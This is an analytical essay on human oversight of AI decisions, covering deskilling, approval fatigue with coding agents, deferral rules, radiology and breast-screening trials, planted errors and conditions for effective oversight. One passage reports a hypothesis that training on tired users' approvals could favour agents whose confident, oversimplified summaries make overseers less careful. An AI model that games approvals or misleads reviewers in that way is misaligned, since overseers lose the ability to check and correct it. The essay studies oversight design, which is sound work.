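Researchers have measured only a small part of how human judgement changes as systems do more of the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, described in Scientific American. All of them did a basic coding task with access to web search and instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Those with the assistant did especially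 badly on questions about finding the cause of an error, which is the skill a code reviewer needs most.

This is good evidence that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but it does not show what happens over a career. An engineer who learns less from each task might do many more tasks, or study the code later when she has to repair it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors are a partial counterexample, since they used AI early in their careers and did not become measurably worse. But each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial could not test people who had never worked without help. The larger claim, that automating junior work will leave organisations without competent reviewers, has been argued but not yet shown.

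This argument is hard to test in time. A firm saves money as soon as it stops giving routine work to juniors, but any shortage of experienced reviewers appears years later, perhaps at a different employer. By the time researchers could compare a generation trained with AI to one trained without it, few people trained without it might be left.

### From one decision to a stream of approvals

The systems in most of the earlier studies produced one output per case, such as a score or a diagnosis. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself. It can search files, run other programs and send messages. Developers often make it ask for permission before it acts, so the person who gave it the task also reviews its actions.

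If the recruiter asks an agent to arrange interviews with 50 applicants, it might check two calendars, book a room, write an email, send it and update a record for each one. That is six actions per applicant and 300 in all. If she takes one minute to check each action, she will spend five hours approving work that she delegated to save time. If 99% of the actions are right, about three will be wrong, and she has to find them among 297 that look much the same.

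The actions also depend on each other. Suppose the agent misreads the date of a public holiday at the start. It then books a room for that day, writes a polite invitation and records the appointment correctly, and each request looks reasonable by itself. To catch the mistake, the recruiter has to remember what the agent assumed 40 steps earlier.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. In their August 2026 position paper, they argue that developers design AI agents around the agent rather than the person using it. An agent displays its plans, reasoning and tool calls in the order and form in which it produces them, often faster than anybody can read. Its interface rarely gives users a clear view of what they need to supervise it, such as its current goal, what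 it has already done and which of its next actions could cause lasting damage. Developers measure success by speed, accuracy and completed tasks, and treat oversight as the user's responsibility.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person using an agent has to pursue her own goal and watch for the agent's mistakes at the same time. They argue that after many harmless requests she stops reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue, and that she also practises the underlying work less, so she is less able to recognise a bad action when she does look. In a study they cite, even experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

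Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals from users, including whether they approved an action. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on those approvals could favour future agents that write confident, oversimplified summaries. Such summaries would make the next users less careful, and their approvals would be an even worse guide for training.

The first part of this argument, about interfaces and volume, is the best supported. The claim about skills relies on some of the same thin evidence on deskilling, along with programmers' self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. None of this evidence follows people who supervise agents over several years. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it potential. The paper's summary, "Oversight degrades the overseer", is therefore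 too strong as a general claim, but the risk is real for somebody who does nothing but approve.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference is real, but users could still adapt. They could learn which requests deserve attention, or they could stop approving individual actions altogether, as company data suggest many do.

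### What companies have reported

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) acknowledges that this "means a lot of clicking 'approve'" and leads to approval fatigue. Users approve 93% of the requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. A high approval rate alone does not show that users have stopped reading the requests.

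Some users avoid the requests by confining the agent to an isolated part of the computer, where it can do little damage. Others switch off all permission checks, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. The company built auto mode as an alternative that lets users delegate approvals, so software does part of the reviewing they were supposed to do.

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces parts of it. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had all its actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that some of the increase may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste.

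Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* presents this as a shift towards stepping in when something seems unusual, while The Decoder stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but it was still low. The two groups are also hard to compare, because users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, while those who have switched off the requests can stop it only by interrupting.

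These figures come from the company that sells the product, and they mostly concern programming, where users choose their own settings and can often test the result. A loan officer cannot test whether rejecting an application was the right decision. Still, coding agents are a large and growing part of some people's jobs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

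Employers have begun to set their own rules. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times. The person who decides therefore probably learned to program without AI and did not produce the change herself. But changes may have to wait for her review. If six engineers each make two changes a day and she needs 20 minutes per change, she spends four hours a day reviewing. That rises to ten hours if AI lets each engineer make five changes. The rule also depends on a supply of senior engineers, who used to gain their experience by doing the work that juniors now give to AI.

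Cognizant, an IT services company, requires a person to sign off certain transactions that its internal agents initiate, such as those that need legal review. TechTarget reports that the company is now moving towards letting agents act by themselves, with a second agent calling a person if a transaction looks out of scope. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, says, "As we trust the system more, we want to delegate more." Delegating more is reasonable if the trust comes from thoroughly checking a sample of transactions, but risky if it comes from a falling number of rejections, because tired reviewers also reject fewer transactions.

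### Watching instead of approving

A defender of agents can accept that approving every step is a bad use of attention and conclude that people should approve fewer steps. If the recruiter has one hour to review the agent's 300 actions, she has 12 seconds for each. If she instead lets the agent check calendars and book rooms without approval, she has three minutes to think about each of the 20 actions that would be hardest to undo, such as sending an offer or deleting a file.

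Anthropic's data are at least consistent with this reply. By its own account, reposted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. But counting interruptions cannot show whether they were needed. For that, Anthropic would have to know what share of harmful actions users stopped and how often they interrupted an agent that was doing well. The same two numbers determine whether a reviewer of single decisions helps.

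Monitoring also works only if the user notices a problem in time. Half of Claude Code's turns, the periods it works before stopping, last about 45 seconds or less, so the user can often check the result almost immediately. But the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. Interrupting the agent after 40 minutes is useful if it has been editing a draft, but not if it sent the wrong email in the third minute. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest where most actions are visible and reversible, as with the phone camera, and where something other than the user's attention holds back the few that are not.

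However, it does not keep people in practice. A programmer who watches an agent and occasionally steps in is in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator. Anthropic measured experience by the number of sessions with Claude Code, not by years of writing code. Many of the people who now interrupt it sensibly presumably learned to program before such agents existed.

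## Which ways of dividing the work make judgement useful?

An organisation can use people in ways other than having them approve every output or watch a system from a distance. In the hiring example, the recruiter could take part at four points.

| Where the recruiter enters | What she does |
|---|---|
| Before the output | Gives her own rating, or facts that only she knows, before the result is final |
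| On selected cases | Decides the applications that a rule sends to her |
| On every case | Sees each result and accepts or changes it |
| Over the whole system | Sets the target and cut-off, checks samples and can halt the run |

*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists features of a decision that should affect how to divide the work, including how clearly anyone can state the goal, how much time there is, and how much of the person's information the AI already has. The paper grew out of workshops and does not test any arrangement. But the question about information is a good one to ask first, because a recruiter who sees only what the software sees can add only a different way of weighing the same information.

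### Asking for the missing fact

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Rouba Ibrahim, Song-Hee Kim and Jordan Tong proposed a way to use what a person knows without letting her make the final prediction. They ask her how much the algorithm should change its prediction to account for information it lacks, rather than asking for her own prediction, as is usual.

Suppose software predicts from the type of operation and the patient's age that surgery will take 120 minutes. The surgeon knows that the patient has scar tissue, which she expects to add 30 minutes. If the hospital asks her how long the operation will take, she also has to weigh the type of operation and the patient's age, which people do inconsistently. She might say 135 minutes today and 165 tomorrow. If she says 135, the hospital cannot tell whether she thinks the scar tissue adds only 15 minutes or has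 misjudged the rest. If the hospital asks only how much time to add to the software's prediction, she can answer 30 minutes without having to weigh the other factors.

The benefit depends on how inconsistent she is. Suppose her judgement of the facts she shares with the software scatters by 20 minutes, and her judgement of the scar tissue by 10. If the two errors are unrelated, her full prediction includes both and scatters by the square root of 20² + 10², or about 22 minutes. Her adjustment includes only the second error, so it scatters by 10. If she judged the shared facts with perfect consistency, the two questions would be equally useful. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proved this in a simple mathematical model, and their experiments with students and online workers supported it.

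The method fails if she does not know what the algorithm has already taken into account. If the software has a record of the earlier operation that caused the scars, she will count it twice by adding 30 minutes. She may also be biased, like the demand planners who raised sales forecasts too readily. But a bias is easier to correct when people give a reason for each adjustment. If surgeons add an average of 30 minutes for scar tissue and those operations run an average of only 18 minutes over the software's prediction, the hospital can add 18 minutes instead.

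Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment in the Philippines divided the work the other way round, with an AI voice agent gathering information in interviews and recruiters using it to decide whom to hire. The AI interviews led to better hiring results, and when applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Recruiters scored the interviews higher when the AI had conducted them, yet gave more weight to a standardised test in their hiring decisions.

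Recruiters made the final choice in every group, so the experiment cannot show how much that choice contributed. A further group, in which a formula chose candidates by combining the interview and test scores, would have shown whether recruiters chose better than the formula. Recruiters who work from the AI's interviews also know only what the AI asked about, a weakness that a one-month result may not reveal. The child-welfare hotline staff, by contrast, could correct wrong scores because they had heard the caller themselves.

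### Judging before seeing the score

The recruiter could also record her own rating before the software shows its score, and then decide whether to change her rating. This should protect her from anchoring on the score.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested judging first and two other ways of making people stop and think. They asked 199 online participants to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. These three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than the group that saw the explanation immediately. Participants liked the more effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

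The main comparison combined the three designs, so it provides little evidence about the effect of judging first alone. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged first were no more accurate overall. A firm should therefore not count on judging first to make its reviewers sceptical.

A better reason to record the recruiter's first judgement is that the firm can then see whether her judgement improves when she changes her mind. She also keeps practising the work. However, reading all 1,000 applications takes her a lot of time, and she may rate them carelessly if she knows the score is about to appear.

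### Sending only some cases to a person

Reading everything is wasteful if the algorithm is reliable on most cases and the organisation knows which ones. Deferral means sending selected cases from the algorithm to a person by a rule set in advance. The rule is to send a case if

person's expected loss + cost of review < algorithm's expected loss

Expected loss is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by what the mistake would cost.

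Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 cases and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 500 errors. If people review every case and reverse 40% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs, they fix 200 errors and create 475, leaving 775. By the break-even condition, this organisation would do better without reviewers.

Suppose it sends people only the 1,000 cases the algorithm is least certain about, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. Reviewers who are right in 85% of these cases make 150 errors. The algorithm makes the other 200 in the 9,000 cases it decides alone, so the total is 350.

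| | Algorithm alone | People review every case | People decide the 1,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 | 300 | – | 150 |
| Errors among the other 9,000 | 200 | – | 200 |
| **All errors** | **500** | **775** | **350** |
| Hours of review, at five minutes a case | 0 | 833 | 83 |

If each error costs $100, the algorithm's expected loss on the 1,000 uncertain cases is $30 a case and the reviewers' is $15. Review is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than $15 a case. On the other 9,000, the algorithm's expected loss is $2.22 a case, so even a reviewer who never made a mistake would have to cost less than that.

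The gain depends on people being good at the cases that are hard for the algorithm. Both may misread a blurred scan, for example. If the reviewers were right in only 65% of the 1,000 cases, they would make 350 errors, and the total would be 550, more than the algorithm would make alone. The organisation therefore has to test its reviewers on the kind of case it plans to send them, because their accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on hard ones.

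### When the algorithm's confidence misleads

The example also assumes that the algorithm is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 1,000 cases it sends to reviewers will contain about 50 errors, and the other 450 will be in cases nobody reviews. Reviewers who are still right 85% of the time will make 150 errors, bringing the total to 600. They would probably do better than 85% on these more ordinary cases, but they would have to be right more than 95% of the time to improve on the algorithm. With reviewers at 85%, deferral helps only if the cases sent to them contain more than 150 of the algorithm's errors.

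Confidence can be misleading for reasons that the algorithm cannot detect. An algorithm that predicts the cost of care may confidently and correctly predict low costs for a sick patient. A data fault like the one in Allegheny County can produce a wrong score with no sign of uncertainty. A person should therefore also check a random sample of the cases the algorithm decides alone. She should find about nine errors in a sample of 400 from the 9,000. If she finds 18, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce that many in only about one in 200 samples.

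Even well-calibrated confidence is not enough. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the borrowers she rates as 90% likely to repay do repay. Suppose an algorithm and a loan officer are both calibrated, and for each of 90 applicants a bank follows whichever is more certain.

| Applicants | Algorithm's estimate of repayment | Officer's estimate of repayment | Number who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
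| 72 | 90% | 90% | 72 |
| 8 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2 |

The algorithm gives 80 loan applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and 72 of them would repay. It gives the other ten a 20% chance, and two would repay. Its estimates are calibrated, and so are the officer's. If the bank lends whenever the chance is above half, it makes ten mistakes by following either of them alone. If it instead follows the more certain forecast whenever they disagree, it lends in every disagreement, because a 90% chance of repaying is a more certain forecast than a 20% chance. None of those applicants would repay, so the bank makes 18 mistakes in total.

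I made these numbers awkward on purpose, and most pairs of forecasters will not behave this badly.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves, however, that any fixed rule for turning the two parties' calibrated estimates into decisions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it in effect always follows the same party. The other party can then step in only for "obvious" cases, and being very confident does not make a case obvious. A broken leg comes close to being an obvious case. For anything less clear, a bank needs its own records of who was right when the two disagreed.

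### Radiologists who worked better beside the AI than with it

The most thorough test of deferral so far used chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image-recognition network from 2019 that had never used clinical histories, so radiologists who saw a history had information the AI lacked. The researchers measured accuracy against diagnoses from five chest specialists.

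The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Access to the clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI's predictions did not improve the assessments on average, although the radiologists moved towards them. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made the assessments worse when it was uncertain.

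Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that together explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the prediction as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60% while an AI estimates 40%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will become more certain that the patient is ill, because 40% is above the 20% base rate. In odds, her estimate is 1.5 to 1. The AI's is 0.67 to 1, which is 2.67 times the starting odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.67 gives 4 to 1, or 80%. With the lower weights that the researchers estimated, she would end at about 65%. But if the AI usually gives about 60% to patients she puts at 60%, then 40% is lower than expected, and she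 should have lowered her estimate.

Having radiologists judge cases before using the AI did not remove the problem. In one version of the experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses.

They then used the data to work out who should read each X-ray for signs of one condition, airspace opacity. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and the AI's at nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases reduced errors and saved $4.90 a patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray alone.

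That is a strong argument for dividing cases instead of showing every prediction to every radiologist. However, nobody has run a clinic this way. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read as well as before if they received only the cases where the AI was uncertain, but they might start to expect disease in every image. The result also depends on radiologists making the two mistakes. Those who combined the evidence correctly should be shown the AI's prediction in many more cases, so training could change the answer. About half of the radiologists (48%) already did better with the AI.

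### One reader or two

The MASAI trial tested AI with real patients in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The AI therefore decided how much human attention each examination received, but never cleared a woman by itself.

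If a tenth of examinations get the top score, the examinations of 1,000 women need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The trial's interim results in 2023 showed a 44% reduction.

The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, which compared the two arms of a trial that had randomly assigned 105,934 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the numbers behind the trial's percentages.

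| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 of 53,043 women (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 of 52,872 women (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial does not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although Telegraph India reports the first row as a 12% reduction. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% fewer and 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI arm was no more than 20% worse, and it did. That is already a good result for a method that saves nearly half the reading.

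The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Later screening might have found some of the extra cancers anyway, and others might never have caused harm. The improvement held for invasive cancers, which is reassuring because they are more likely to cause harm than growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue.

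The AI in the trial both allocated readers and pointed to suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show which of these changes helped. Another weakness is that if the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, only one radiologist will look at her images, and that radiologist will also have seen the low score. The rate of interval cancers suggests that this did not happen often enough to cancel the benefits in Sweden. The founder of an Indian radiology company told the news agency PTI, in remarks published by Telegraph India, that such results would be hard to repeat in India because equipment and image quality vary so much between hospitals there. A hospital would need to check the AI's scores on its own images before using them to decide who gets a second reader.

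### If someone must look at every case

Deferral is not always possible, because a law or professional rule may require a person to consider each case. The organisation can then try to make that person a better reviewer.

People usually propose explaining the AI's recommendations, but on average explanations have had disappointing effects. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI.

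Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had opposing effects. The direct effect was that participants who found it transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with those attitudes gave up right answers more often. The researchers randomised only the explanations and measured attitudes in a survey afterwards, so the causal chain is less certain than it looks from the statistics. The findings still suggest telling the reviewer plainly that the decision is hers, a precaution that takes little effort.

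A reviewer also needs to learn how the system fails. Berger and colleagues used detailed records from three experiments to follow people from case to case. Participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when the cases contained some useful sign of who was right. A lender that cannot wait years for defaults could have its reviewers practise on old loans with known results.

Planted errors give reviewers feedback while they work. The organisation adds wrong outputs to the queue, records whether the reviewer catches them, tells her afterwards, and makes sure that none of them takes effect. Airport security services do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted errors also give the reviewer more reason to stay alert, because they make errors less rare. If a queue of 1,000 outputs contains ten real errors, adding 50 planted ones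 raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to nearly 6%.

Planted errors also measure the share of errors a reviewer corrects, if the organisation plants enough of them. If she corrects eight of 20, her true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 64%. If she corrects 40 of 100, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%. The organisation also needs to include some outputs it knows are right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

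The main risk is that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. In Matschak and colleagues' car experiment, the algorithm was right 98% of the time and its few mistakes were hard to detect, so they altered the data to produce clearer ones. An employer that did the same would overestimate its reviewers. It should base planted errors on mistakes the system has made. In hiring, this works for a misread date or a missing licence, but less well for a doubtful judgement about who would do the job best, because nobody can be certain the output is wrong.

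Reviewers may not want to check everything anyway. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee a language model that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI tended to overmark, or to concentrate on borderline cases. In doing so, they were moving towards a form of deferral by themselves. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors people caught.

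### Controlling the system as a whole

A person can also work on the decision system instead of individual cases. She chooses the target the algorithm predicts, sets the cut-off, reads sample cases, compares results between groups and stops the system when something is wrong. The clearest evidence for this role comes from the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, where changing the target reduced bias far more than doctors' case-by-case review had. Controlled experiments on it are scarce because a researcher would have to randomise whole organisations instead of cases. Public agencies would produce some of the missing evidence if they tested each algorithm and its oversight before use, as Green proposes.

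Random samples can miss faults that affect few people. If a form turns away homeless applicants, who make up one in 100 applicants, a random sample of 400 will contain about four of them. The auditor should therefore take extra samples from small groups and from complaints. Reading random cases also keeps her in practice, because she sees ordinary applications as well as exceptions.

Finding a fault is of little use if nobody can act on it, as Robodebt showed. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, which Faas and colleagues summarise. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own actions, which she may lack if she is exhausted, and the intention to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues hold that all four are necessary and that together they are enough.

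The conditions help identify why a particular arrangement fails. Colleen Taylor recognised Robodebt's false debts but could not stop the scheme. A recruiter who has to confirm 930 rejections using only a name and a score for each has the power to intervene but lacks the knowledge. Staff who risk discipline for departing from an algorithm's projection have a reason not to want to intervene.

Predicting success from the conditions is harder. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could reject any output, had the recording in front of them and had no obvious reason to do the job badly, yet they failed to notice when the AI's performance collapsed. They arguably lacked knowledge, since they believed the AI was far more reliable than it was, but this became clear only after the researchers had counted the physicians' mistakes. An employer can check in advance whether a reviewer has authority,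 time and access to the file, but to find out whether she knows enough, it has to test her on cases with known answers.
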